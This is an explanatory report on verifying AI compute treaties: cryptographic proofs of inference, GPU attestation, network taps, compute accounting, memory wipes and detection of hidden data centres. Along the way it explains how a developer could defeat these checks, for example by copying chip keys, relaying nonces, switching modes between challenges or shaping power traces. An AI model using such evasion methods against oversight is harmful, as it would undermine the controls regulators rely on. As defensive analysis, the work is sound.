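Verifiable homomorphic encryption would provide both privacy and verification. The regulator would send encrypted questions, and the developer would return encrypted answers with a proof that it had used the committed weights. The proof would have to cover the homomorphic computation, which is already 23,000 times larger than the ordinary one. If proving that computation took 94 times as long as running it, as in FlashProve's heaviest test, one 128-token question would take about two and a half hours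 on an H100. With an overhead of 10,000 times, closer to that of fine-tuning proofs, it would take 11 days. The higher figure may be more realistic, since homomorphic encryption spends much of its time on operations that benefit less from the shortcuts for matrix products.

Random sampling does help here. The developer has to process all 1,000 questions under encryption, but the regulator can wait for the answers and then demand proofs for 30 of them. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the answers, the sample would expose it about 96 percent of the time. For the small model, the proofs would take between 75 hours and 330 days of one chip's time, which would cost at most about $16,000.

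*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* gets some verification almost free by hiding a test inside the question:

1. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions. A mask stops them from influencing the real question, or the question from influencing them.
2. The provider runs the model under homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, so it can't tell which tokens are the extra ones.
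3. The user compares the model's scores at those three positions with the correct ones, which a trusted party has worked out in advance.

The check separates models very well. On the paper's distance measure, honest runs differed by at most 10.9, while the closest dishonest case, a model given one extra training step, differed by 471. The three extra tokens can be placed in a 100-token question in about 177,000 ways, so a provider is unlikely to guess their positions.

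But a provider who falsifies one of the 103 positions goes undetected 97 percent of the time. The paper argues that this saves the provider almost no computing. That is a good answer for a provider trying to save money, but a developer under a safety audit has a different motive. In some protocols, the developer could make a refusal more likely by adding a constant to the scores at the last position, without reading the question. The method also assumes public weights.

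Scaramuzza and colleagues compare several such systems. IMMACULATE proves a random sample of answers and links the rest in a chain of hashes. Arc produces short audit receipts up to 10,000 times faster than approaches that commit to the data with hashes. ZKAudit proves properties of training and data for real image and recommendation models, and an auditor could use it to look for copyrighted material. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits on demand, and that methods needing less computation are better for a constant stream of answers. They describe the proofs as evidence for an auditor to weigh against the law, rather than as a finding of compliance.

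The table compares the tools with what the regulator needs. "Complete reporting" means the developer has declared every model it should have. A company could pass the audit with the committed model while using a more dangerous one internally.

| Tool | Secrecy | Correct execution | True inputs | Complete reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Hides the questions from the developer | No | No | No |
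| Multiparty computation, secure against curious parties | Hides both sides' inputs if everyone follows the protocol | No | No | No |
| Multiparty computation, secure against cheating parties | Hides both sides' inputs | Yes | Only that the weights match a commitment, if the function checks this | No |
| Proof without zero knowledge | No | Yes | Only that the weights match a commitment | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides the weights, but the developer sees the questions | Yes | Only that the weights match a commitment | No |
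| Verifiable homomorphic encryption | Hides the questions, and the weights if the developer masks its results | Yes | Only that the weights match a commitment | No |

A secure enclave, a sealed area inside a processor, also offers secrecy and correct execution with far less computing, as long as both sides trust the chip.

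## Signing keys inside AI chips: what an attestation shows

A secure enclave adds little computation because the verifier trusts the chip instead of checking its arithmetic. That trust depends on a secret key that the manufacturer puts in the chip. Nvidia's H100 and its successors sign their attestations with such a key.

A valid attestation shows that someone able to use a particular key recently signed particular measurements. A treaty verifier wants to know that a specific, unmodified chip in a specific building ran a specific workload. To conclude that from the attestation, the verifier has to trust the vendor, the factory and whoever guards the building. A domestic regulator may be willing to trust them, but a rival state probably isn't.

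### One attestation on an H100

Nvidia keeps most of the design closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), worked out much of it by intercepting messages between the chip and the software that controls it. Their account fits the outline that Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give in a company white paper:

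1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts, code that nobody can change checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next. This is secure boot.
3. The chip hashes its firmware and settings. These hashes are the measurements, and there is room for 64 of them. The chip also mixes its fused secret with some of the measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would lead to a different key.
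4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, or nonce.
5. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values.

The nonce stops the owner from replaying an old report. Secure boot blocks firmware that Nvidia didn't sign, but Nvidia also signed the old versions, including any with flaws it later fixed. The measurements let the verifier see which version the chip loaded.

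The last step depends on Nvidia. The verifier uses one Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads the reference values from another. Using a different company's checker doesn't necessarily remove this dependence. Intel's attestation service, for example, checks the evidence from an Intel processor but forwards the evidence from the GPU to Nvidia.

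### What follows from a valid report

A small example using RSA shows how a verifier checks a signature. RSA is older than the scheme in Nvidia's chips, but the logic is the same. The private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To sign the number 2, the chip raises it to the power 7, which gives 128, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. Anyone with the public key can check this signature by raising 29 to the power 3, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, the number that was signed.

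The check uses only 33, 3 and 29, so it would give the same result if a laptop in another country had used the 7 to compute the 29. The verifier can therefore conclude only that someone able to use this key signed these measurements after the nonce went out.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries that a GPU attestation covers. They include the state of the certificates, the signature, the comparison of measurements, whether the nonces match, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No entry covers the chip's location, what program it is running, how many operations it has performed, or how long it has been on.

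To reach "this chip, unmodified, in this building, ran this workload", the verifier needs further premises:

- The key never left the chip. If someone copied it, the copy can sign any measurements its holder likes.
- Nvidia issued certificates only for keys inside real chips. A certificate for a key kept in a file would pass every check.
- The design has no backdoor, such as a hidden command that makes the chip sign measurements it never took.
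- The chip that answered is the chip in front of the inspector. The owner could pass the nonce over a network to a genuine chip elsewhere and return its genuine report.
- The measured software is the software that matters for the rule.

Timing the reply helps a little with the fourth premise. A reply that arrives within a millisecond of the request comes from at most 150 kilometres away, which can place a chip in a region but not in a particular building.

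Outsiders can't easily check the third premise. In its protected mode, an H100 is supposed to treat the host computer as untrusted. Gu and colleagues tried to read about four million of the chip's register addresses from the host in that mode, and 1,042 returned values. Nvidia hasn't published what most of its registers do. Gu and colleagues don't claim that any of these registers is a backdoor. They also found that part of the traffic between processor and GPU is unencrypted, so a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop some commands. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

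### The software that the measurements leave out

Nvidia's reference values cover the chip's start-up firmware and the driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU. They don't cover the model or the training code. Two H100s could produce matching measurements while one simulates the weather and the other trains a model above a treaty's limit.

The processor next to the GPU can fill part of this gap. Nvidia's protected mode works only with a protected virtual machine, a sealed software environment on an Intel or AMD processor that the computer's owner can't look into. The processor can attest to which software started there. If that software were a public program that launched only declared jobs and logged each one, the two attestations together would give some evidence about the workload.

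This adds a second vendor to trust. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also effectively defeats the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on security flaws in the Intel and AMD versions. The logging program is also hard to write. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how trusted system software could identify the code, model and data on a chip when the owner is trying to disguise them.

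Nvidia designed the protected mode for customers who rent a GPU and want to keep their data from the owner of the data centre. The design therefore assumes that the user inside the virtual machine is trustworthy and that the host may not be. Under a treaty, the suspect is the developer inside the virtual machine, who may also own the data centre. The same secrecy that protects a hospital's records from a cloud company would hide a forbidden training run from an inspector, unless the inspector's own software was running inside the virtual machine.

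Nvidia's H100 has counters that track how many arithmetic operations it performs, and some proposals would adapt them to enforce limits on training. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the chip's full protected mode switches performance counters off because they could reveal what a program is doing. A development mode keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but Nvidia meant it for programmers tuning their code.

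On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a protected virtual machine can include at most eight GPUs. A run on 16,000 chips would need at least 2,000 of these machines, and the verifier would have to establish that they were all working on the declared run. Each report also describes the chip only at the moment it is made. If the verifier sends a nonce every day at noon, the owner can restart the chip in ordinary mode after it responds and switch it back before the next one. Frequent challenges at random times would make this harder, and they take almost no computing.

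Attestation's main advantage over proofs is that it slows computation far less. Protected computation inside an H100 runs at about normal speed, with the slowdown mainly in transfers to and from the chip, while FlashProve multiplies GPU time by up to 94. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other way of checking claims.

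### Physical attacks on the key

Nertney and Mandakolathur give Nvidia's position that the protected mode should withstand "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to eavesdrop on the connections between a processor, its memory and a GPU. Nvidia treats "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Gu and colleagues class opening the chip's package to probe inside it as a sophisticated attack, and note that this would probably destroy the chip.

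The position is reasonable for Nvidia's customers. A cloud company that took its own servers apart to read a tenant's data would risk its whole business for little gain. But a state that has signed a treaty owns the building, has years to work and can afford to ruin chips. It could also practise on spare chips that no inspector ever sees, a problem Cankaya raises for monitoring equipment in general.

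In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys from commercial secure enclaves. A report signed with such a key passes the same checks as a genuine one until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

Hardware keys still have some value because extracting them costs money. Garrett, a security developer, estimates in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that extracting a key from a TPM, a small security chip found in most servers, costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. Extracting one from a GPU may be much harder or easier, but the figure allows a rough calculation.

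Suppose a developer wanted 10,000 registered H100s to appear idle while they performed 10²⁶ operations, which would take about eight months. Each chip has its own key, so the developer would have to copy 10,000 keys. At $30,000 per key, this would cost $300 million, while the computing would cost about $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company trying to save money wouldn't do this, but a government might, and the price per key would probably fall with practice. If the register of chips were incomplete, it would be simpler to use unregistered chips, which never have to answer a challenge.

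Stealing a key higher up the chain could do far more damage than stealing one chip's key. Anyone who obtained the key Nvidia uses to sign device certificates could create any number of convincing identities for chips that don't exist.

### Tying the key to the chip

Several proposals try to make the key harder to separate from the chip, or the chip easier to trust.

A physically unclonable function derives the key from tiny differences between chips that no factory can control. For example, when the power comes on, some memory cells tend to settle at 0 and others at 1, in a pattern unique to each chip. The chip rebuilds the key from this pattern when needed, so the key isn't stored while the power is off.

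The readings vary slightly, so the chip also stores some public correction data. Suppose five cells read 10110 in the factory and the chip must store a single key bit, 1. It compares 11111, the key bit repeated five times, with 10110 and stores 01001, which marks where they differ. Later one cell flips and the chip reads 10010. Flipping the two marked positions, the second and fifth, gives 11011. Most of those digits are 1, so the key bit is 1. Someone who finds only the stored 01001 learns nothing about the key bit, because a chip whose cells read 01001 and whose key bit was 0 would store the same data.

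This protects a chip that is switched off or in transit, but while the chip is running, the key still exists inside it. A dishonest vendor could also sell chips that only appear to work this way and keep a list of their keys.

Tamper-evident enclosures have a more modest aim. Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to show when someone has opened it, which is the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear sites. This standard is suited to deterring a cheater who needs to stay hidden. But someone has to inspect the enclosure, and a key copied the day after an inspection would work until the next one.

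OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the small circuit that holds the keys and checks the first firmware. Anyone can check them for backdoors, including a government that distrusts the American companies behind much of the work. But reading a design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, as is getting such designs into leading AI chips.

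If that comparison worked, random sampling would help here too. Scanning every layer of a chip usually destroys it, so inspectors could scan only some of the chips. If 1 percent of the chips in a shipment had altered circuits, scanning 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 chips in 100,000 were altered, the chance would be about 3 percent. Sampling would work best against a cheater who needs thousands of altered chips for a large hidden training run. A backdoor in the shared design would be in every chip, so any scan would capture it, though inspectors might not recognise it.

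The most ambitious proposal adds a separate guarantee processor. As Ansari describes it, this small chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out. It could count operations as they happen, which ordinary attestation doesn't do. Its designers recommend building it on OpenTitan or Caliptra. All the guarantees would depend on this one component, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip.

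An alternative design spreads the job over as many as 10,000 blocks on the AI chip, each able to switch off part of the chip. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would be exposed across the chip's surface with no enclosure of their own.

| Approach | What it adds | Whom the verifier still has to trust |
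|---|---|---|
| Physically unclonable function | No stored key to find in a chip that is switched off | The vendor, to build it honestly and keep no copies |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Signs that someone opened the hardware | The maker of the enclosure and the people who inspect it |
| Open-source root of trust | A public design in which experts can look for backdoors | The factory, until someone can match chips to designs |
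| Guarantee processor | A count of operations and a view of the workload | The maker of that processor and of its enclosure |
| Many small blocks on the chip | No single part whose failure defeats the rest | The AI chip's designer and factory |

### Vendor trust at home and between rivals

In domestic regulation, trusting the chip vendor is often acceptable. The regulator, the developer and the vendor answer to the same courts, and a vendor that issued false certificates for a customer would risk prosecution. The alternative, relying on figures that developers report themselves, is weak, and Ansari finds that compute rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on it. Ansari would start with the counters already on the chips, even though they are the easiest option to cheat, and keep guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

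Between rival states, what an attestation shows depends on which side makes the chips. If the United States were checking a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia GPUs, it could probably trust Nvidia, but would worry about what the owner had done to the chips. If China were checking an American data centre with the same GPUs, the vendor and the prover would be on the same side. Washington could order Nvidia to certify keys that existed only in software, and all six steps would still succeed. With Huawei chips, the positions would be reversed.

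Cankaya's design for low-trust verification treats any chip that the state relying on it did not make and assemble itself as untrusted, even after an inspection. Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". The design includes unclonable functions, seals and signing keys as useful extra layers, but never depends on them alone.

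Joint control of the factories might reduce the problem. Plan A would put auditors from both countries there, who could guard the signing equipment and watch Nvidia install the keys. They would have to cover every site that can create identities. For the security chips in its network switches, Nvidia runs a separate certificate issuer for each manufacturing facility. Auditors would also arrive too late to watch keys being installed in chips already in use, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

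### Keys that nobody can update

Even if the vendor is honest and the chip is intact, an attestation still depends on the security of its signature scheme. In the toy example, anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can use the public key to work out that the private key is 7, without touching the chip. Nvidia's chips use elliptic curves, which protect the private key with a different mathematical problem whose difficulty depends on the size of the curve. Until recently, experts estimated that breaking P-256, a common 256-bit curve, would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and breaking P-384 about 2¹⁹².

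That confidence weakened in December 2026. The NSA (2026), which protects the US government's most sensitive systems, urged the operators of those systems to move immediately to signatures and encryption designed to resist quantum computers, partly because of the AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography now in use. It also warned that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update, and that some devices may need replacing.

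Specialists disagree about how much to read into the wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the agency asked operators to look for those curves while still allowing P-384 and RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred P-384 and would have led to the same list without any new attack. Garrett adds evidence for Valsorda's reading by noting that the Chrome browser will soon stop trusting P-256 for the certificates that vouch for other certificates, but will keep trusting 2,048-bit RSA, which experts used to consider weaker.

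Nvidia seems to be on the safer side of this line for now. Its *API Documentation* includes certificates with 384-bit keys for the H100's chip family, although these belong to Nvidia's checking services rather than to individual GPUs. Nvidia says the security chips in its switches also sign with P-384. A large quantum computer would break P-384 too. Garrett finds that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, which puts them on the less safe side.

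A software update can switch to a new signature scheme, but it can't change a key burned into a chip's fuses. While the old key is still safe, a vendor might use it to certify a new key created by the firmware. That wouldn't be enough if the chip's permanent start-up code still checked firmware with the old scheme, because anyone who broke that scheme could sign false firmware. Valsorda makes the general point that signatures become safe only once nothing in the system trusts a weak key.

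Some proposals for future chips would have the same problem. In one, 10,000 small blocks would check licences with compact elliptic-curve circuits, using public keys stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. A signature in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum replacement, is at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for P-256, so it may not fit into a block of 40,000 transistors.

Signatures age better than encryption in one respect. A verifier who received and dated a report in 2026 can still rely on it if someone breaks the signature scheme in 2030, because the break came too late to forge a response to the 2026 nonce. But the H100 and the processor agree on encryption keys through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which a quantum computer could also break, so anyone who records their encrypted traffic today might be able to read the weights later.

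## Network taps, seals and inspectors: facts a proof cannot reach

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations under a treaty that caps every run at 10²⁶. It proves the whole run, and its chips sign valid attestations. Another 20,000 chips at an undeclared site each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 8 × 10¹⁸ in total. A secret run there reaches the cap in 12.5 million seconds, about 145 days, and then continues past it. Every proof still verifies, because the proofs cover only the declared run, which the developer reported accurately.

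The hidden site isn't especially large. Its 20,000 chips would cost $600 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. One forecast had Nvidia shipping 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so the site would hold little more than 1 percent of a year's output. Finding it takes evidence about shipments, buildings and people. Even at known sites, a verifier needs equipment on the cables and guards at the door.

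### Recording traffic without reading it

The most detailed plan for known sites is the one Naci Cankaya drew up at MIRI in 2026 for use between rival states. It assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all of its own companies. It is still only a design, and Cankaya published it as a draft so that specialists could point out its mistakes.

The design relies on the fact that a secret training run is of little use until its results leave the machines. A verifier therefore doesn't have to see inside the chips if it can account for every byte that comes out. Chips work in units of a few hundred, which keep the heavy traffic of a running model to themselves, and a network tap sits on each unit's link to the outside. Recording then works like this:

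1. The tap copies the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets. It has no software to attack, and it can't tell a chat from a file download.
2. The hashes leave on a glass fibre that splits in two, so the developer and the verifier receive the same signal.
3. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The developer stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which is its claim about which hashes belong to which job.

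The verifier holds only commitments. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data. The light itself could also carry a hidden signal, so the developer converts the hashes to an electrical signal and back before passing them on. Another splitter lets the verifier's equipment check that the developer forwarded the hashes unchanged.

The verifier decides later, and elsewhere, whether the traffic broke a rule. A tap should be as simple as possible because it runs all the time, right beside the developer's secrets. Judging the traffic takes complicated software that will change whenever the rules do. The delay also lets the verifier test old records with newer software, so a cheater would have to fool tests that nobody has written yet.

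The plan suits chips used to answer requests better than chips used for training. A large training run spans thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, so the monitored unit would have to be as big as the run, or the taps would have to sample much faster links. Engineers are still testing whether that is feasible. Even on the slower links, much of the traffic is remote logins, file loads and scheduling messages, and it is unclear how much of this a developer could reproduce on demand.

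### Re-running samples in an isolated room

The verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer fails the check if it can't produce the traffic behind them. The traffic goes into a small room inside the data centre. The room has no outside network connection and holds three clusters, one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the work and tests it against the rules.

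A verdict leaves the room only if all three clusters agree, and when nothing is wrong it may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. The verifier's cluster therefore can't hide stolen weights in the verdict, and the developer's cluster can't force a pass. A rigged cluster could still disagree on purpose, and the missing verdict would leak one bit of information to the cluster's owner. The two sides would agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

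Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully vouch for. The design puts a simple, trusted device in charge of them. The device gives the fast chip the inputs but not the output the developer claimed, then compares the two outputs itself, so a rigged chip can't fake a match.

The comparison can be exact. In tests with unmodified software, Cankaya got answers that were identical to the last bit when the chip type, the software versions, the format of the weights, the way the model was split across chips, and the number of requests in the batch all stayed the same. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so the developer has to log just one extra whole number each time the model runs. Some programs for compressed models were exceptions because they have the same problem with the order of addition as the backward pass of attention. For most answers, though,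 a developer can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback. They would remove the need for the room, because none of the verifier's machines would handle the developer's data. MIRI prefers the room until proofs mature, but its figures suggest that they are nearly mature for some rules. In its example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day, and 100 GPUs running zkLLM, the 2024 prover, could produce about 11,000 proofs daily. If no proof failed that day, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the answers were false.

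FlashProve takes about nine seconds per proof, so one GPU could make about 9,400 proofs a day, although for texts only half as long. The taps would also fix the main weakness of auditing with FlashProve, that the developer supplies the list of answers. Each proof would then have to show that its answer matched the bytes the tap had hashed.

### Guards, glass and untrusted chips

Verification fails if someone can run a cable around the network tap, so the design requires physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen seals and components. Seals alone would not be enough, because nobody can show that a seal will hold against a state whose abilities are unknown.

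A server can also leak data by radio or through its power cable. MIRI considers it far more realistic to keep such leaks below a kilobit a second than to eliminate them. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text describing a training trick would take less than a minute. The verifier can tolerate such a slow leak of weights from the developer's servers, but the isolated room needs much stricter shielding because the developer can't tolerate a training trick leaking out of it.

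Each side has good reason to distrust chips made by the other. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the trace impurities that make silicon conduct, which adds no circuitry and is unlikely to show up even under an electron microscope. MIRI reports that arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, the two sides therefore share only parts that contain no logic. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. For everything else, each side brings its own machines and compares the results.

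### A warhead test that never records the secret

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Two older systems, CIVET and TRIS, measure the object's radiation, analyse it inside a closed device that both sides have to trust, and show the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a warhead test that avoids recording the secret design. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into detectors that register hits as bubbles in a gel, without electronics. The pattern of hits would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring its count to a fixed total.

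A genuine warhead might let 300, 700 and 500 neutrons through to three detectors, with an agreed total of 1,000 for each. The owner preloads the detectors with 700, 300 and 500, so each reads 1,000 after the test and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed material, 800 neutrons might reach the middle detector, which would then read 1,100. Real counts fluctuate, so the owner also randomizes the preloads in a way that keeps the fluctuations from revealing anything.

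An owner with a fake warhead could preload the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead, perhaps one taken at random from a deployed missile, and randomly chooses which of two preloaded detector sets to use with each object. Half of the time, the set tailored to the fake is used with the reference, which exposes the cheating. After five rounds, the chance that the owner goes undetected is 1 in 32.

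The 2014 evidence came from computer simulations, and two years later Glaser, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes. The measurement itself doesn't reveal the secret, so nobody has to trust a computer to hide it. But the test only shows that two objects are alike. The evidence that the reference is a real warhead comes from the inspectors who watched it come off the missile, and the test can't find a warhead hidden in a tunnel.

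AI verification has the same two limits and no equally neat measurement. A network tap copies the data itself, so somebody has to guard a record that contains the secret.

### Accounting for the chips' time

A developer could also run secret work on declared chips during hours that it reports as idle or slow. Compute accounting compares the computing that a site could have done with the computing that its declared work explains. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it with external sensors:

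- Count the hours that the chips were active, and work out how many of them the declared jobs would need if the developer ran them efficiently.
- Estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use, and limit how far it may exceed the declared number.
- Compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce.

A rough example shows how the first method can go wrong. An H100 commonly trains at about half its theoretical speed, and at that rate the declared run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations takes 50 million chip-hours. A verifier who believed 40 percent was the highest achievable rate would accept a claim that the run took 62.5 million. The developer could use the extra 12.5 million chip-hours to train the same model for another 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put its total over the cap.

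A stricter verifier who assumed 60 percent would make the opposite mistake. The declared run would account for only 41.7 million hours, and an honest developer would have to explain 8.3 million more. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed speed, with compensation if necessary, but between rivals this would mean handing over technology.

They give no single margin of error and warn that "significant error bars may remain". A chip's useful output ranges from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its maximum, depending on the job. A developer with secretly faster software could exploit that range, as it could with the proofs of declared answers.

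A power reading doesn't show exactly what a chip computed, because the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the temperature and the chip's age. Chips also recompute some values during training to save memory, which uses power without adding to the useful total. The same reading may fit several different jobs. Suppose one server's power use fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer could declare 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but run 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The verifier could object that no sensible operator would assign the jobs as declared, but only if it knew enough about both servers to notice.

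The third method has to work even against deliberate imitation. The reader of Plan A who argued for sampling proofs also asked an AI model to train a small network so that a graph of the chip's power use over time traced the outline of a reclining man. The outline was imperfect but recognisable, and every multiplication was part of real training.

Accounting for compute to within a narrow margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be easier but less precise. Compute accounting is therefore best suited to agreements that can tolerate a modest amount of undeclared work. That tolerance will probably shrink, since developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability.

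### Memory wipes

Network taps monitor what leaves a group of chips, but the chips could still hold the partial results of a secret run in memory for weeks and send them out a little at a time. Regularly wiping the memory would destroy those results, though it is hard to prove that hardware the verifier doesn't trust has been wiped.

*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes early tests on Nvidia's H200 chips. The machine fills all its memory with numbers it could not have had beforehand, and the verifier requests the numbers at random positions. If the numbers fill the whole memory, there is no room for anything else. Sending them over the network could take two to three hours for one rack, so the machine generates them from a short seed.

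If the machine generates the numbers itself, a cheat could store only some of them and recompute the rest when asked. To prevent this, each number is a hash of several earlier ones, so recomputing one means redoing a long chain of hashes. In Amodo Design's set-up, the processor could do about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for a reply. Recomputing any number the verifier might ask for would take at least 65,536 hashes, so a correct reply shows that the number was in storage.

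The chain also makes the wipe slow, because most of the hashes are only intermediate steps toward the ones the machine stores. Filling 130 gigabytes of memory with one long chain would have taken about 61 hours. Splitting the memory into many short chains cut this time sharply. Scaling up that result gives an estimate of 43 minutes for one compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system.

The often-quoted figure of 24 hours is the projected time to fill the disks, based on a test of one disk. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the whole disk took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take about a day, or less if it wrote to several disks in parallel.

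The amount of memory left unwiped is less certain. The reader of Plan A estimated about 110 terabytes across a full rack. Solid-state disks have spare capacity that the computer can't normally reach, and a developer who rewrote the disks' control software could hide data there. Amodo Design expects less than one gigabyte to remain, but that estimate seems to cover only the memory that a minimal operating system occupies. Both problems are reasons to keep disks out of the racks. Without disks, a daily wipe would take about 3 percent of the chips' time.

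The wipe also has to cover every connected machine at once, or the developer could move its data from one to the next. According to MIRI, a server can fetch a number from a neighbour's memory in a microsecond or two, well within Amodo Design's one-millisecond limit. The verifier would therefore have to disconnect the machines from each other or set a much shorter time limit. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

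### Finding a site that nobody declared

Taps, meters and wipes don't help with the 20,000 hidden chips in the opening example, because the verifier doesn't know where to use them. The most systematic approach is to track chips from the factory to their destruction. Inspectors would pick registered chips at random and ask to see them. If the hidden chips came from a register of two million, 1 percent of the register would be missing, and checking a few hundred chips would probably turn up at least one missing chip. This check would miss chips that were never registered, so Plan A also puts auditors in the factories and traces older chips.

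Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment keep records, and a data centre of this size would draw roughly 25 megawatts. Satellites might spot the building or its heat, but Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can put a data centre underground or inside another kind of facility. Hiding it also carries risks. Few companies have ever built a data centre underwater, for example, so hiring one would mean more people who might talk. Splitting the work among many small sites would defeat satellites more easily than it would defeat chip tracking or whistleblowers.

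A secret project needs builders, maintenance staff, buyers and accountants as well as AI researchers. Public papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 95 percent with 300 insiders and 26 percent with 30. A government would pick the 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the real chance might be lower. As AI becomes able to do more of the engineering, fewer people will be involved.

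Encrypted messaging does little to protect a whistleblower whose computer or home is under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send many relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Employees could also use a supervised computer to read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Someone who didn't know about a hidden site might still notice that half of a declared project's staff had been borrowed from elsewhere.

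Interviews and spying could add to this evidence. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But other countries can't easily check an intelligence agency's claims, especially if the agency has a reason to accuse a rival.

### Deterring a cheater who must stay hidden

No layer here is certain to catch a violation, and MIRI argues that none has to be. It borrows the covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, a party that cheats only if it expects to escape notice. The verifier can deter such a party by making the chance of detection times the cost of being caught larger than the gain from cheating. If a violation is worth $10 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $50 billion, a detection chance above 20 percent is enough.

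Three independent layers of verification that each have a 20 percent chance of catching a violation have a 49 percent chance together, but only if the violation has to pass through all three. Network taps and power meters at a declared site can't detect training at a hidden one, so only chip tracking, insiders and intelligence can help catch it. Detection also won't deter a government that thinks the prize is worth almost any penalty, or that no longer minds being seen to break the treaty.

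A cheat could also blame a failed check on a silent chip fault, but such faults would rarely turn up in a sample. At the highest rate that Peigné and colleagues cite, the fleet of 200,000 GPUs would suffer about 480 a day. If each fault spoiled one of the day's 17 billion answers, a daily sample of 11,000 would include a spoiled answer about once every nine years. If each fault spoiled a batch of 100, the sample would include one about once a month. Inspectors could investigate such rare failures one at a time. Bugs in the new monitoring software would probably cause more false alarms than chip faults would, and only long testing would show how many.

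Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier faced with an unclear result first ask for an explanation, then sample more heavily, then demand access for more people, and in an extreme case call for the clusters to shut down while it investigates. They point to the standing commissions that arms-control treaties set up to deal with such doubts early.

### What the hashes contribute

Cryptography would still help the people and instruments that find a hidden site. A tip might arrive two years after the event, and by then a developer that had made no cryptographic commitments could have rewritten its logs. Under the MIRI design, the verifier would already hold hashes of the traffic from that period. It could demand the original traffic and look for a model that arrived at the declared site from an unexplained source.

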